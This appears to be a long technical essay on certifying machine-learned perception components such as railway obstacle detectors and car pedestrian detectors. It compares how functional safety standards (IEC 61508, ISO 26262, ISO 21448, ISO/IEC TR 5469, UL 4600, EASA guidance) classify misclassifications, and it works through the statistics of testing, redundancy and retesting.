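Engineers can calculate the effect of modules failing together without knowing the cause. As with the two pressure sensors in the damp cabinet, they can assume that a fraction of each module's failures affects all the modules at once. If this fraction is one in a hundred, the chance that all three modules miss an obstacle is at least 0.01 × 0.0016 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. At two obstacles a day, this gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, 13 times the target.

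| Module failures shared by all three | Dangerous failures per hour | Meets the target of 10⁻⁷? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | No |
| 1 in 100 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | No |
| 1 in 20 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | No |

To meet the target, the shared fraction must stay below about 0.00075, or 1 failure in 1,340. A fourth module would hardly help if it shared the same failures. If the shared fraction were 0.01, the train would still have 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour after every channel's miss rate was halved to 0.02, because shared failures fall only in proportion to the failures of a single module.

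### Counting the misses that coincide

Engineers could run both channels on the same images and count how often both miss the obstacle, instead of comparing pixels. Two independent channels with miss rates of 0.04 would both miss about 590 of 367,702 obstacle images. The channels in the poor-light example would both miss about 3,400, a difference too large to be due to chance. A team that measured a module's joint miss rate could use it directly instead of multiplying the channels' rates.

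The same approach works for all three modules but takes much more data. To meet the target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, the whole system can miss at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of obstacles, or about 1 in 830,000. To be 95 per cent confident of this, the engineers would need to test about 2.5 million independent obstacles and find none that all three modules missed. Measuring the shared fraction takes just as much data. To show that it is below 0.00075, they would need about 4,000 failures of a module, none of them shared, and a module that misses 0.0016 of obstacles would take 2.5 million obstacles to produce that many failures.

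If each train met two obstacles a day, a fleet of 1,000 would meet 2.5 million in about three and a half years. Drivers could still operate the trains while they carried the detectors, so collecting the evidence need not put anyone in additional danger. But the engineers would have to count each obstacle only once, because successive images of it are not independent, and any change to a network during those years might make the earlier results unusable. Collecting images in other ways would be quicker, but someone would have to show that difficult obstacles appear in them as often as on real lines.

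### A rule written for hardware

EN 50129 is a European functional safety standard for railway signalling electronics. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, it accepts redundancy as a way to make a system fail safely only against random hardware faults, not against faults in hardware design or software, or against imperfect machine learning.

Gleirscher and colleagues describe the misclassifications in this design as both systematic and random. In their failure analysis, they assume that development to SIL 4 has removed systematic faults from the ordinary hardware and software, leaving only hardware faults and the detectors' "systematic residual" errors. But they also multiply the detectors' error rates, as they would for relays, and call it a "simultaneous random false negative" when two channels miss the same obstacle.

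A failure can be described as both random and systematic up to a point, because a quasi-random failure is systematic but still has a probability. Multiplying two detectors' error rates, such as 0.04 by 0.04, to get the probability that both fail requires the additional assumption that obstacles missed by one detector are no harder than usual for the other. Calling the failures random or systematic doesn't establish this assumption, and it would be false for two copies of the same network, which would miss exactly the same images.

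The channels in this design are deliberately different, so the reason for the rule in EN 50129 applies to them less strongly than to identical copies. How much less depends on the shared fraction, which nobody has measured for these detectors. Gleirscher and colleagues nevertheless justify three modules with another rule from EN 50129. They say the train doesn't need a way to detect that all three have failed at once, because each module fails less than 2 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour. Nearly all the failures in that rate are misclassifications, and the standard's acceptance of redundancy doesn't cover those.

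They conclude that engineers can't certify the detector under the existing railway standards alone, and turn to UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that allows for remaining errors from machine learning. UL 4600 sets no numerical targets for each SIL, so the limit of 10⁻⁷ still comes from the older approach to functional safety. Gleirscher and colleagues consider the detector "already certifiable today". *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) presents a way to check how a train's vision system reads signs, also meant to support certification under UL 4600, but describes full certification as "currently out of reach".

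## Which category do current standards and regulators use?

Gleirscher and colleagues turned to UL 4600 because the railway standards did not account for errors that remain after careful development. Other standards committees have faced the same problem. Some still classify a learned component's errors as systematic failures and add methods for controlling them, while others put these errors in a separate category or ask the manufacturer to justify its claims. Several now accept a measured error rate as evidence but give little guidance on estimating accident risk from that rate.

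### The old entry in IEC 61508

The second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, includes a table in Part 3 that rates software design techniques for each SIL. It gives "artificial intelligence – fault correction" no rating at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Developers may still use such a technique at those levels if they explain why in the safety plan and the assessor agrees.

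The row concerns programs that respond to faults while the system is running. Part 7 describes them as forecasting faults, correcting them and supporting maintenance. Suppose the boiler's pressure sensor starts to drift. A program detects that the sensor's readings no longer match the temperature and substitutes its own estimate of the pressure. The assessor can't tell in advance what the trip will do, because that depends on how the program corrects the fault. Braband and Schäbe were therefore right that the row doesn't cover a network that only reads the dial.

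That doesn't help its developer much, because the network is still software. Its misreadings are therefore systematic failures under the 2010 text, and the budget for random hardware failures doesn't cover them. Part 3 also calls for a specification, a design that reviewers can trace back to it, and verification at each step. A trained network has none of these in the usual form. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

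The 2010 edition is still current. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), a catalogue entry for Part 3 of the third edition, lists the text as in development and gives 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting. The entry's list of significant changes does not include the old row on AI.

The list does include a clearer distinction between the SIL required of a safety function and the "systematic capability" of its software, a grade from 1 to 4 for how well development has guarded against systematic faults. Another change moves the analysis of how software might fail from the final assessment to the design of the architecture, when developers can still act on it easily. Both changes concern how rigorously software is developed, and none of the listed changes gives software a failure rate.

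### Functional insufficiency in cars

ISO 26262 has the same difficulty with learned components. Werling, Faller and colleagues developed the safety argument for BMW's first car that lets the driver look away from the road. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (2025), they say the main obstacle is the principle that developers must resolve every error they identify. Suppose a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within one metre. No current perception system can do this with certainty, so enough testing will always find violations, and a developer who had to eliminate them all would never finish.

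ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. According to Werling and colleagues, the standard separates these insufficiencies from the "faults" of ISO 26262 because they need different measures. Developers look for situations that expose a weakness, improve the function or restrict its use, and repeat the process. They keep monitoring the car after release. A missed pedestrian is therefore neither a random hardware failure nor an ISO 26262 fault.

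ISO 21448's category of functional insufficiency is broader than machine learning. For example, it includes a radar that can't distinguish a parked car from a bridge. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) states that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. However, TR 5469 refers readers to an annex of ISO 21448 for the implications of machine learning.

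#### Numerical targets under ISO 21448

Manufacturers can set numerical targets under ISO 21448. Werling and colleagues give the example of a system that steers to keep a car in its lane while the driver watches the road. If the system suddenly jerked the steering wheel, the driver would have no time to react, so this hazard gets ASIL D. Engineers can prevent it with a simple limit on how hard the system may steer, which doesn't depend on the camera. If the car drifts gently out of its lane, the driver can usually correct it, so ISO 26262 requires little. The manufacturer can choose an acceptable rate for these failures under ISO 21448, such as one per 1,000 hours, and check it on the road. About 3,000 hours without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the system meets this target.

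This division of work depends on the driver. BMW's system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour without the driver having to watch. No simple limiter can replace the ability to see a pedestrian, so the perception system has to be both free of ordinary faults and accurate enough. For such cars, ISO 21448 suggests dividing the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components. Werling and colleagues complain that the standard is vague about how to do this and only mentions the statistical methods a manufacturer would need.

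They describe their own method with a car that has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Zero misses in 1,000 trials doesn't prove that a sensor never fails, so Werling and colleagues treat every miss rate as equally plausible before the test and average over the rates that remain plausible afterwards. This gives estimates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss the pedestrian, and if their misses are independent, the probability is:

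*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Werling and colleagues calculate that testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as many as they needed by testing the sensors. The smaller number depends on assuming that different kinds of sensor fail independently, which they do only for a first analysis. If heavy spray blinded two of the sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, the failure probability would be at least 10⁻⁴, nine times the estimate. Their full framework includes a separate analysis of dependent failures.

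BMW used this framework to get the car approved, so a regulator has accepted at least one manufacturer's safety argument that includes error probabilities for perception. The numbers in the published examples are illustrative, and approving one system with a low top speed doesn't commit the regulator to the method in general.

#### An awkward boundary

Werling and colleagues object to using two vocabularies for one product because developers must keep two sets of documents consistent, and responsibility for a problem can end up assigned in neither. They also find the name of ISO 21448's subject, "safety of the intended functionality", misleading when it covers a sensor's mistakes. They write, "The intended behavior of the system is certainly not to misdetect a pedestrian." They add that engineers outside the car industry consider a sensor's insufficiency part of functional safety.

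Their framework largely avoids the distinction between random and systematic failures. They separate uncertainty from variation in the world, such as whether a pedestrian steps out, from uncertainty that more data can reduce, such as a sensor's true miss rate. They concede that some cases are hard to classify but consider this unimportant because both kinds of uncertainty can go into one probability calculation. They apply the same statistics to components with and without machine learning wherever they can.

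Pavlitska and colleagues apply the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 to five limitations of neural networks, including poor performance on unfamiliar data, and assign ASILs to the resulting hazards as they would for a malfunction. One of their safety goals is to detect objects reliably in driving scenarios that the network has not seen before. But an ASIL indicates how much care developers should take with a hazard and doesn't limit how often the network may miss something. ISO 26262 sets numerical limits only for hardware, so a developer whose analysis yields ASIL D still has no target for the network's error rate.

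### Two later documents for learned components

The German rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61, which draws on the lifecycle that Putzer helped to develop, goes further than ISO 21448 in adapting the language of functional safety. It adds "uncertainty-related failure" as a third kind, alongside random hardware failures and systematic failures. These failures come from the uncertainty of the AI component rather than from a worn part or a programmer's mistake. Because the term names a kind of failure, while "functional insufficiency" describes a weakness, a safety analysis can include it alongside the two older kinds.

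The term suits a network that meets its specification and still misses a pedestrian in unusual clothing. It is harder to apply to detector A, which misses all wheelchair users because its developers left them out of the training data. The network's output is uncertain in the sense that no data support it, but the omission is also an ordinary development mistake that the team can correct. If the assessor classifies these misses only as uncertainty, the team may measure them instead of collecting photographs of wheelchair users. Adding a third kind of failure therefore requires a rule for errors that fit two kinds.

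ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a type of document it can issue faster than a full standard. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in cars. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning risks among the documents they compare. It covers robustness, generalisation, reliability, predictability and bias, and recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness tests and additional training data.

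Werling and colleagues observe that the emphasis moves from program code to data and development tools. A month before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) found in their survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that safety standards for AI in cars paid less attention to data than general AI standards did. The shift partly answers that criticism. They also point out that fine-tuning makes earlier validation obsolete, so a carmaker that buys a trained network and fine-tunes it on its own photographs has to validate the result itself.

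ISO/PAS 8800 allows numerical targets. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that the developer of the AI component starts with measurable requirements, such as error rates or probabilities, already derived from the acceptable risk for the vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They object that neither of those two standards explains how to derive such requirements for a car that drives without supervision.

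That missing step can matter more than the choice of category. In Pai's airport example, the same budget for the same sign permitted a miss rate per image of about 1 in 8 if misses were independent, and about 1 in 8,600 if the team allowed for any arrangement of misses. A developer who receives one of these limits as a finished requirement can follow a detailed process for AI and still deliver a detector whose miss rate is a thousand times too high, or spend years trying to improve one that is good enough.

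### Three classes in TR 5469

TR 5469 applies to industry in general and comes from the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. It is a technical report, so it informs developers without setting requirements. Its vocabulary repeats the definition of a systematic failure from IEC 61508 and adds no new kind of failure. Instead, it sorts the technology into classes:

- Class I technology can be developed and reviewed under existing functional safety standards.
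- Class II technology can't fully meet those standards, but additional methods can make up the difference.
- Class III technology can't meet them either, and nobody knows methods that would reduce the risk enough.

One product may contain components from several classes. The libraries that carry out a network's multiplications are ordinary programs and belong to Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. In 2022, Braband and Schäbe similarly separated the code from what the network has learned.

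The report combines the class with a usage level, which describes what the AI does. The examples below apply the levels to the boiler.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions within the safety system | Reads the dial and triggers the shutdown |
| A2 | Works within the safety system without making such decisions | Checks the pressure sensor for signs of drift |
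| B1, B2 | Helps to develop the safety system, with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decisions by the function developed | Suggests test cases for the trip's program |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Controls the burner, which affects how often the pressure rises |
| D | Is separated so that it can't affect the safety function | Forecasts fuel orders on another computer |

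At levels A to C, learning must be finished before the system goes into service, while at level D it may continue. Levels A to C therefore exclude the hardest case in Hunter's exchange with Ladkin, a detector that adapts to the desert and loses its ability to recognise raincoats. A Class III model is acceptable only at level D, because the report identifies no adequate set of methods for the other levels.

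#### How the report treats errors

TR 5469 treats misclassifications as systematic. It explains that functional safety shifted its focus from random hardware failures to systematic failures as software replaced hardware, and that machine learning requires a longer list of measures against them. Developers of a learned component have no complete specification to check, and can't test each safety measure separately, because retraining to reduce one risk may increase another, as it did with detector A.

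The report adds that a model is often deterministic, but its output can seem probabilistic because nobody can fully describe its environment. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition describes the result as "a new type of uncertainty beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments". It calls extending the statistics of random hardware failures to AI a relevant and relatively new approach.

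TR 5469 in effect treats misclassifications as quasi-random failures, though it doesn't use the term. Developers who can't prove that a core function is correct may derive an acceptable failure rate from the target for the whole system, if they justify it. That rate and the required confidence determine the size of the test. The test gives a confidence interval for the largest error rate, not an absolute upper limit, and the interval is valid only if the test data resemble the data in service. Kläs and colleagues used this approach for stop signs.

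It also suggests including rare but dangerous events more often than they occur, so that their share of the data reflects risk instead of frequency. The team then has to weight each group by its share of demands on the road before comparing the total with a failure budget, as with the test set that contained extra low-sun images.

The report recommends that redundant networks differ in their developers, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware, because this makes systematic failures less likely to coincide. A developer who relies on redundancy should also show, possibly by simulation, that no common cause makes the networks fail together. Testing for joint failures is more direct than Gleirscher and colleagues' comparison of pixels, but a simulation of dusk can reveal only failures that depend on the features of dusk it reproduces.

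Whether a neural network may trip the boiler depends on whether it belongs to Class II or Class III, but TR 5469 does not firmly assign neural networks to either, so someone has to judge whether the additional methods reduce the risk enough. An engineer who trusts a measured error rate will tend to choose Class II, while one who wants to identify the fault behind each error may choose Class III. TR 5469 is also not quite consistent about Class III, since it identifies no adequate methods for that class but allows developers to use statistical evidence in justifying it.

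### From the report to requirements

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 adopts these classes, which it calls "software technology classes" and relates to what people generally call artificial intelligence. The proposed scope appears on BSI's consultation page for Part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. IEC 61508 would apply as it stands to Class I software, and in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to Class II software. A BSI page for Part 3 mentions all three classes, but its sentence about Classes II and III is incomplete.

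A note in the Part 1 draft allows a SIL to apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A computer that runs a Class III network could therefore have a SIL 2 hardware rating, which would be no evidence that the network reads the dial correctly 99 times out of 100. A buyer who sees "SIL 2" on the computer could easily mistake the rating for such evidence.

TS 22440 has at least three parts, and Part 1 will contain requirements where TR 5469 has only advice. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's description of the project, TS 22440 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI used to develop either, and developers should use it with the relevant functional safety standards. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to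 ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

If the third edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, developers of Class II software will have a standard that depends on an unfinished document. TR 5469 could guide them in the meantime, but it contains no requirements, so an assessor can't certify compliance with it.

### UL 4600 and the burden of argument

UL 4600 is instead built around a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a product is safe enough. Pavlitska and colleagues note that the standard explicitly recognises problems with neural networks, such as non-determinism and deliberately manipulated inputs, and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. The manufacturer may use an error rate in its argument but must choose and defend the target itself, as Gleirscher and colleagues did when they took theirs from SIL 3.

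The manufacturer can begin without settling whether a misclassification is random or systematic, but it has to defend how it uses the classification. If it multiplies the miss rates of two cameras, it has to show that their misses are independent. If it accepts 140 known misses, it has to explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. Evidence can help resolve disputes over these claims, but two competent assessors may still accept different arguments because neither has a fixed limit to compare them with.

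### Aviation

Aviation software rules avoid failure probabilities by design, so a learned component with a measurable error rate fits them especially badly. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work with them and leaves more independent systems for later.

EASA's main addition is "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to training. Applicants have to find and correct errors in the learning process, such as unsuitable data, and show that the trained model reaches a specified level of performance and generalises well enough to new inputs. A gap in the training data is therefore a development error, which fits the view that misclassifications are design faults. The errors that remain after careful training count against a performance requirement.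 This is closer to the view that misclassifications are random, although EASA can ask how often they occur without calling them random hardware failures.

The concept paper asks applicants to quantify how well their model generalises. Delseny and colleagues calculated that classical bounds would require far too much training data for this. A test on separate data can't by itself support the target for a level A function.

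The paper is guidance and has no legal force. EASA began to turn its ideas into formal rules in November 2025, when it published a proposal on the trustworthiness of AI for public comment. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been preparing a joint standard (ARP6983/ED-324) on developing aircraft products with machine learning. It was still unpublished in mid-2025. Pai's 2023 account describes a committee divided over whether models have failure rates. If that division is typical of the field, reaching agreement on the standard has probably been difficult.

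### The positions side by side

| Document | How it treats a learned component's errors | Numerical target for them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, second edition | Systematic failures by definition | No share of the hardware budget | In force since 2010 |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Depends on the technology class; refers to TS 22440 for Class II | A SIL may apply to the hardware that runs the model | Close of voting 13 November 2026 |
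| ISO 26262 | Faults that developers must resolve | For hardware only | Current edition published 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies, separate from faults | Yes, for the vehicle; vague about components | Published 2022 |
| VDE-AR-E 2842-61 | Uncertainty-related failures, a third kind | Putzer's related proposal is a rate, λ_AI | Published German rule |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI | Yes, but assumes that somebody has already set it | Published December 2024 |
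| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Systematic, with behaviour that seems probabilistic | Yes, with a justification | Published 2024; no requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Builds on the work in TR 5469 | Not yet final | Part 3 in committee draft in April 2026 |
| UL 4600 | Risks that the safety case must address | The manufacturer chooses and defends it | Published |
| EASA concept paper | Development errors in training; performance limits afterwards | Yes, as a performance requirement | Guidance from 2024; rule proposal November 2025 |
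| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Process standard for machine learning | Not yet final | Unpublished in mid-2025 |

### What a third category leaves open

A separate category lets a developer acknowledge that a detector will always make some errors, without attributing them to worn-out parts or promising to eliminate them all. ISO 21448 also requires developers to keep looking for weaknesses, so its category is not simply an excuse for known errors. The newer documents largely agree that misclassifications are not hardware failures and that someone should try to reduce them.

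They agree much less on how to count such errors. Suppose a fleet of test cars drives for 1,000 hours and 500 pedestrians step into their path, each appearing in 40 images. The detector misses six of the pedestrians for 15 images each, long enough that the car brakes too late, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Every error is a functional insufficiency, and an engineer can report the test in three ways.

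| What the engineer counts | Result | Compared with the ranges in IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed images | 90 in 20,000, or 0.0045 | Looks like SIL 2 |
| Pedestrians for whom the car brakes too late | 6 in 500, or 0.012 | SIL 1 |
| Late braking per hour | 6 in 1,000, or 0.006 | 600 times too frequent for SIL 1 |

The first result is not a probability of failure on demand, because a single missed image doesn't make the car brake late. The second result is, but IEC 61508 uses that measure only for functions needed no more than once a year, and these cars need to brake for a pedestrian every two hours. The relevant measure is the hourly failure rate, and by that measure the detector is nowhere near good enough to perform the safety function alone. Renaming the six events "uncertainty-related failures" would not help the engineer choose which row to use.

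It also wouldn't tell the engineer whether a second detector would reduce the six to nearly none. If all six pedestrians crossed on one foggy evening, a second camera would probably have missed them too, and another 1,000 hours in clear weather might produce no late braking at all. Under every document in the comparison, the engineer still needs a description of where the cars will drive, evidence of how the errors are related, and a reason for the target.

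## What does each position let a certifier accept?

Even when a railway has a description of where its detector will work, independent test data and a justified target, a certifier's approval can still depend on how that certifier classifies the detector's errors. For example, a railway might have cameras at 1,000 level crossings. When the barriers close, a trained network looks for obstacles on the track and keeps the signal red if it finds one. On average, each crossing has an obstacle on the track when the barriers close once every two years, so the network faces about 500 demands a year. The whole function must meet SIL 1, which limits its probability of failure on demand to 0.1, and the railway allots a tenth of this to the network's misses. The network may therefore miss at most 1 obstacle in 100.

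The cameras have recorded 1,000 such incidents over the past two years. The team trained the network on pictures from another railway and now tests it on one picture from each incident. We can assume the incidents are independent and typical of future ones. The network misses three obstacles.

### How many demands a test needs

If a network misses a fraction *p* of obstacles, its chance of detecting *n* independent obstacles in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true miss rate is below *p*, a team needs enough obstacles to bring this chance down to 0.05. For small *p* the chance is about e^(−*pn*), which equals 0.05 when *pn* is about 3, so the team needs about 3/*p* obstacles without a miss. For 99 per cent confidence it needs about 4.6/*p*.

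The team can still make the same claim after one miss if it tests about 4.7/*p* obstacles in total. The chance of at most one miss in *n* obstacles is about (1 + *pn*) × e^(−*pn*), which falls to 0.05 when *pn* is about 4.7.

| Limit on the miss rate | No miss, 95% confidence | No miss, 99% confidence | One miss, 95% confidence | Time to record the 95% test without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 460 | 470 | 7 months |
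| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 | 60 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 47 million | 60,000 years |

The railway can easily meet the first row's requirement. With 1,000 incidents, the team could even allow four misses and still be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 0.01. A good network is also less likely to fail a larger test that allows some misses. A network with a true miss rate of 0.002 has only a 55 per cent chance of detecting all of 299 obstacles, the exact number needed for the first row, but a 95 per cent chance of missing no more than four in 1,000.

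The same arithmetic applies to equipment that works continuously, with hours in place of demands. Braband and Schäbe give 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. These figures differ by a factor of only a hundred, although the failure-rate limits for the two levels differ by a factor of a thousand. Each SIL covers a range of failure rates, and the two figures seem to use different ends of it. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, asks a developer to show that the rate is below the upper end, which takes 3 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. The table in Annex D of IEC 61508-7, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, uses the lower end and so requires ten times as many hours at each level. Braband and Schäbe's figure for SIL 1 matches Annex D, and their figure for SIL 4 matches Ladkin's.

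The choice affects how long a developer has to test. A thousand units running continuously would complete 3 × 10⁶ hours in four months, 3 × 10⁸ hours in 34 years and 3 × 10⁹ hours in 340 years.

### Targets that no test can reach

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long such a test would take for an aircraft system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. The system's average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Ten thousand copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce a failure, and developers can rarely afford to test more than ten.

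Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but process them quickly. If a system with the same target needs to respond only once a month and a tester can check a response in a tenth of a second, the test takes 16 days. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. The crossing detector is much closer to this exception. A computer that takes a tenth of a second per picture could process 30 million pictures in five weeks, but the railway doesn't have 30 million independent incidents to test it on.

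Simulated pictures would provide enough test cases, but they would have to be extremely realistic. If one real obstacle in a million had a feature that the simulator never produced, and the network missed all such obstacles, its miss rate would be at least 10⁻⁶. That is ten times the limit in the last row of the table, and the simulated test would not detect it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a record without failures lets us predict. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no earlier opinion about it. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours is then *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). This is one half when *t* equals *t*₀, so a program must already have run for 10⁹ hours without a failure to have an even chance of running for another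 10⁹ hours without one.

They did not consider the aviation target excessive, because even at 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, a system has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

The same reasoning applies to modest targets. If the crossing detector had found every one of 299 obstacles, it would have only about a 3 in 8 chance of getting through its first 500 demands without a miss. A certifier who approves it should therefore expect misses in service and decide beforehand what to do about them.

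### Accepting a measured rate

A certifier who treats misses as quasi-random failures calculates a 95 per cent upper limit of about 0.0077 from the three misses in 1,000. This is below 0.01, so the network passes. The computer and the program code still have to meet the usual standards, but nobody has to explain the three misses.

The railway then installs the detector. In the first ten months, the detector meets about 400 obstacles and misses one, a stalled van. Adding this record to the test gives 4 misses in 1,400 and lowers the upper limit to 0.0065. The certifier is now more confident in the detector than before it missed the van, because the 399 detections outweigh the miss. The detector would have to miss five of the 400 before the combined limit rose above 0.01.

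This calculation is valid only if the railway finds out about every miss. If the van's driver restarts the engine and leaves before the train arrives, nobody is hurt, and the railway may not notice that the signal should have stayed red. Somebody therefore has to check the recordings, including those in which the network found nothing.

The time needed for a new test adds to the temptation to stop improving a network that already meets its limit. Even if the team could retrain the network to miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 instead of 3, they would need seven months to record another 299 obstacles for the test. Daniels and Tudor would also limit a claim to the hardware used in the test, so even a new computer at the crossings could require more evidence.

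The greater danger is false precision, because the figure of 0.0077 allows for chance in which 1,000 incidents occurred but not for mistakes in how the team collected them. Suppose the staff who searched the recordings overlooked 5 obstacles for every 1,000 they found, and the network misses those too. The upper limit would then be about 0.0127, and the network would fail. Kläs and colleagues allow for such mistakes in their stop-sign example. If one label in a thousand may be wrong, the classifier must miss fewer than 64 of the 100,000 signs instead of fewer than 149.

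The confidence level is also easy to misread. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, consider a program that testers have shown, with 99 per cent confidence, to fail on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. There is a 1 per cent chance that the failure probability is higher than that, and the test gives no limit on how much higher. An assessor may overlook this and act as if the probability were 0.001.

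### Requiring a correction

A certifier who treats misses as design faults wants to know what caused the three misses. Two of the missed obstacles were empty flatbed trailers, which are barely higher than the road. The third was an ordinary van, and the team can't explain why the network missed it.

Littlewood and Wright describe a nuclear regulator who took this position on a reactor's protection software. The tests had to give 99 per cent confidence that the software's failure probability was below 10⁻³, which takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. Statistically, one failure in about 6,600 demands would have been equally good evidence. But the regulator would not have licensed a protection system with a known fault, however good its record, so after any failure the developers would have had to remove the fault and test again.

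The railway's team therefore adds pictures of trailers and retrains the model. It can't test the retrained model on the same 1,000 incidents, because it has already used them to decide what to change. Kläs and colleagues require test data that was not used to build or tune the model, so the team has to wait for new incidents.

#### How long the second test should be

Littlewood and Wright show that treating a corrected program as new and repeating the original test can be too lenient. This rule gives no credit for anything the old program did correctly, but it also ignores the failure, and an early failure is evidence that the developers did poor work or that the problem is hard. Littlewood and Wright propose two other rules, both of which start with a test of 4,602 demands. One keeps the original requirement, a limit on the failure probability, and counts all demands so far, including the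 failure. The other instead requires a prediction, such as 99 per cent confidence that the software will handle the next 46 demands correctly.

| First failure occurs on demand | Further demands needed to limit the failure probability | Further demands needed for the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

If the failure comes late, the rule based on a limit makes the second test shorter than the first, because the earlier successes still count, while the rule based on a prediction always makes it longer. Littlewood and Wright prefer the second rule because a regulator wants to know how the system will perform.

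Both rules assume that the corrected program is at least as reliable as the old one. Littlewood and Wright admit that a bad correction could make the program worse without limit, and that they have no model for this. The assumption is harder to defend for a network because retraining changes the weights throughout, so the old network's successes are weak evidence about the new one. The old network's misses are still evidence about the team and the difficulty of the task. A cautious certifier would ignore the successes but require a longer test because of the misses.

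Such caution is useful because teams can retrain a network easily and often. Suppose a team produces 14 versions, each with a miss rate of exactly 0.01, and tests each on 299 new incidents. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 51 per cent, although none is better than the others. A certifier who sees only the successful test would be misled, so they should ask how many versions failed.

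#### Corrections bring smaller and smaller gains

Correcting every miss also brings slower gains as a system improves. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a military-style command and control system, the average time to the next failure was about 289 units after 40 failures and corrections, and about 1,054 after 130. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, while the rest take longer to find and removing them helps less.

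Butler and Finelli extended such a trend to the aviation target. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and the last fault would take an average of 340,000 years of operation to appear. Like these late faults, a rare kind of obstacle would take a long time to appear. If it accounts for 1 incident in 10,000, it will occur on the railway about once in 20 years.

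A certifier who refuses to approve a network with known misses may therefore never approve one. Even if the retrained network starts its test with no known misses and has a true miss rate of 0.003, about a third of the target, it has only a 41 per cent chance of detecting the 299 obstacles in a row it needs to pass. The crossings have no detector during the seven months of each test, when about 300 obstacles will be on the track as the barriers close. The original network would have found nearly all of them.

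The same problem arises if the network misses a van after entering service. Since every crossing uses the same network, a strict certifier would withdraw it everywhere until the team had corrected the fault. That is sensible if a signaller can watch the cameras in the meantime, but otherwise the crossings would have no detector at all instead of one that misses a few obstacles.

#### Relying on the development process

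The certifier could instead accept evidence of careful development, as IEC 61508 does for ordinary software. For the crossing network, this would include the data specification, label checks, reviews of the training procedure and an explanation of each known miss. This evidence is valuable, but the railway can't determine from it how many obstacles the network will miss.

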